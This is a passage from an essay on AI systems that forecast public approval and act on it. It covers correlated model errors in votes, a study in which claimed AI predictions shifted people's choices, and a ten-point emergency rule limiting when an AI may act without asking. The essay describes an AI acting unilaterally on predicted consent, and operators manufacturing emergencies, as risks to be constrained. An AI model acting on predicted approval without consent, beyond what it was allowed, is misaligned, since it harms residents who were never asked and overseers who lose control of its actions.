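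Finally, they doubt that a crowd of models would judge as well as a crowd of people. The Condorcet jury theorem explains why large groups can judge well. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a factual question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If one model casts all 101 votes and makes the same error every time, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, but Habermolt's agents often wrote very similar opinions, which suggests that shared errors are a real problem.

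The best reply to the complaint about losers is to separate predicting votes from counting them. A model could predict each person's vote, show it to her and let her change it. An ordinary program would then count the votes by a published rule, and the count would be as easy to check as an election's. People may be unable to inspect how the model predicts a vote, but they can't inspect how a human voter decides either. This answers much of the complaint, although a loser still can't tell whether other people's predicted votes match how those people would have voted.

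The system answers the complaint best if people actually check and correct their predicted votes, but then it is close to an ordinary vote with the ballot already filled in. If most people never look, the result depends on a default, and the region has to decide what their silence means, as England does with organ donors.

Lazar and Manuali also accept that these democratic values matter much less when a group is choosing how a chatbot should talk than when the state is using force, so their argument is weaker when the decision is small. They do want language models used in informal public life to translate documents, explain policies in plain language and help people find reliable information, all of which make it easier for citizens to answer for themselves.

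### Forecasts that change the answer

A forecast may also influence the choice it is supposed to predict. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a game in which people could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. Players were told that the second held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In one experiment, 15 per cent of people gave up the sure dollar when a random process had supposedly filled the second box. More than 40 per cent did so when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, although no AI had made a prediction.

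In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each one. The prediction was always "both boxes" for half of them and "one box" for the rest. The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people changed their behaviour. An observer who looked only at the accuracy might have thought the AI was learning.

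These results do not show that a published forecast would change the outcome of a vote. The players' money depended on the prediction, whereas a resident who hears that her neighbours will probably approve of a plan can ignore it. The rise in accuracy came from the group whose second box was always empty, and some of those players may simply have learned that taking it alone paid nothing.

Acting on a forecast of people's approval is dangerous because it changes the situation in which they later give their answers. Suppose a system starts dividing water in a new way, and farmers replace their crops to suit. A year later, a vote to keep the plan might pass even though a vote to adopt it would have failed. The operator could then cite the result as proof that the system was right to predict approval.

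Human forecasters influence people too. When Naito and Shirado described everyday situations, such as a job interview, predictions by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than those by an AI. Few people would ban opinion polls because of such influence. An operator can also keep its forecasts from influencing the answers used to test them by sealing the forecasts, putting the question to a random sample and only then comparing the answers with the forecasts. This has to happen before the system acts, because afterwards there is no way to find out what people would have said if it had waited.

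### A sketch of an emergency rule

The case for letting an AI act without asking is strongest in an emergency, so the American research rule is the natural model. The sketch below shows what a similar rule for AI might contain, with placeholder time limits.

1. A legislature authorises the practice, and a regulator approves one system, one area and one list of actions at a time. If a regulator refuses, the operator must tell any others that are considering the same system.
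2. Before approval, the operator explains the plan to the people it may affect, including those most likely to lose, and asks them about every emergency it can foresee.
3. The system may act only if serious harm would occur before the residents or their council could answer, and no existing instruction covers the case.
4. Each identifiable group must be likely to do better than if nobody acted.
5. The system must choose the most easily reversed action that would prevent the harm.
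6. While there is time, it must try to reach an official who can approve or refuse. If it reaches only a junior engineer, she can refuse but not approve.
7. If the system predicts that a substantial group would refuse, it must not act. A prediction that everyone would agree is not enough by itself to let it act.
8. An independent committee can stop the system at any time, using controls that the operator can't override.
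9. The operator tells residents within a day. The action ends after a week unless the council votes to continue it.
10. The operator publishes the outcome, including who gained and who lost, and compares its forecast with the answers of a random sample.

In the overturned tanker case, the system would have about forty minutes. It would spend perhaps ten of them calling the duty officer and the engineer at the treatment works. If neither answered, it would close the intake and switch the town to stored water. Residents would get a message in the morning, and the council would decide whether to keep the intake closed. The system could not use the spill to introduce its plan for the drought.

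Like Ruth's sister, the junior engineer can object but not consent. The sketch, like the FDA, gives more weight to a predicted refusal than to a predicted approval. As a result, the system might fail to help in a disaster because it wrongly predicted that people would object. The regulator could reduce the danger by asking residents beforehand about the most likely disasters, as the second condition requires.

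The hardest condition to enforce may be the one that defines an emergency, because an operator could let a slow problem grow until there was no time left to ask, and then act. A committee reviewing the case should therefore look at when the operator first knew about the problem, as well as how little time remained when it acted. The committee should also watch for repeated emergencies of the same kind, since after a second spill, for example, people in the region have had time to decide what they want done about a third.
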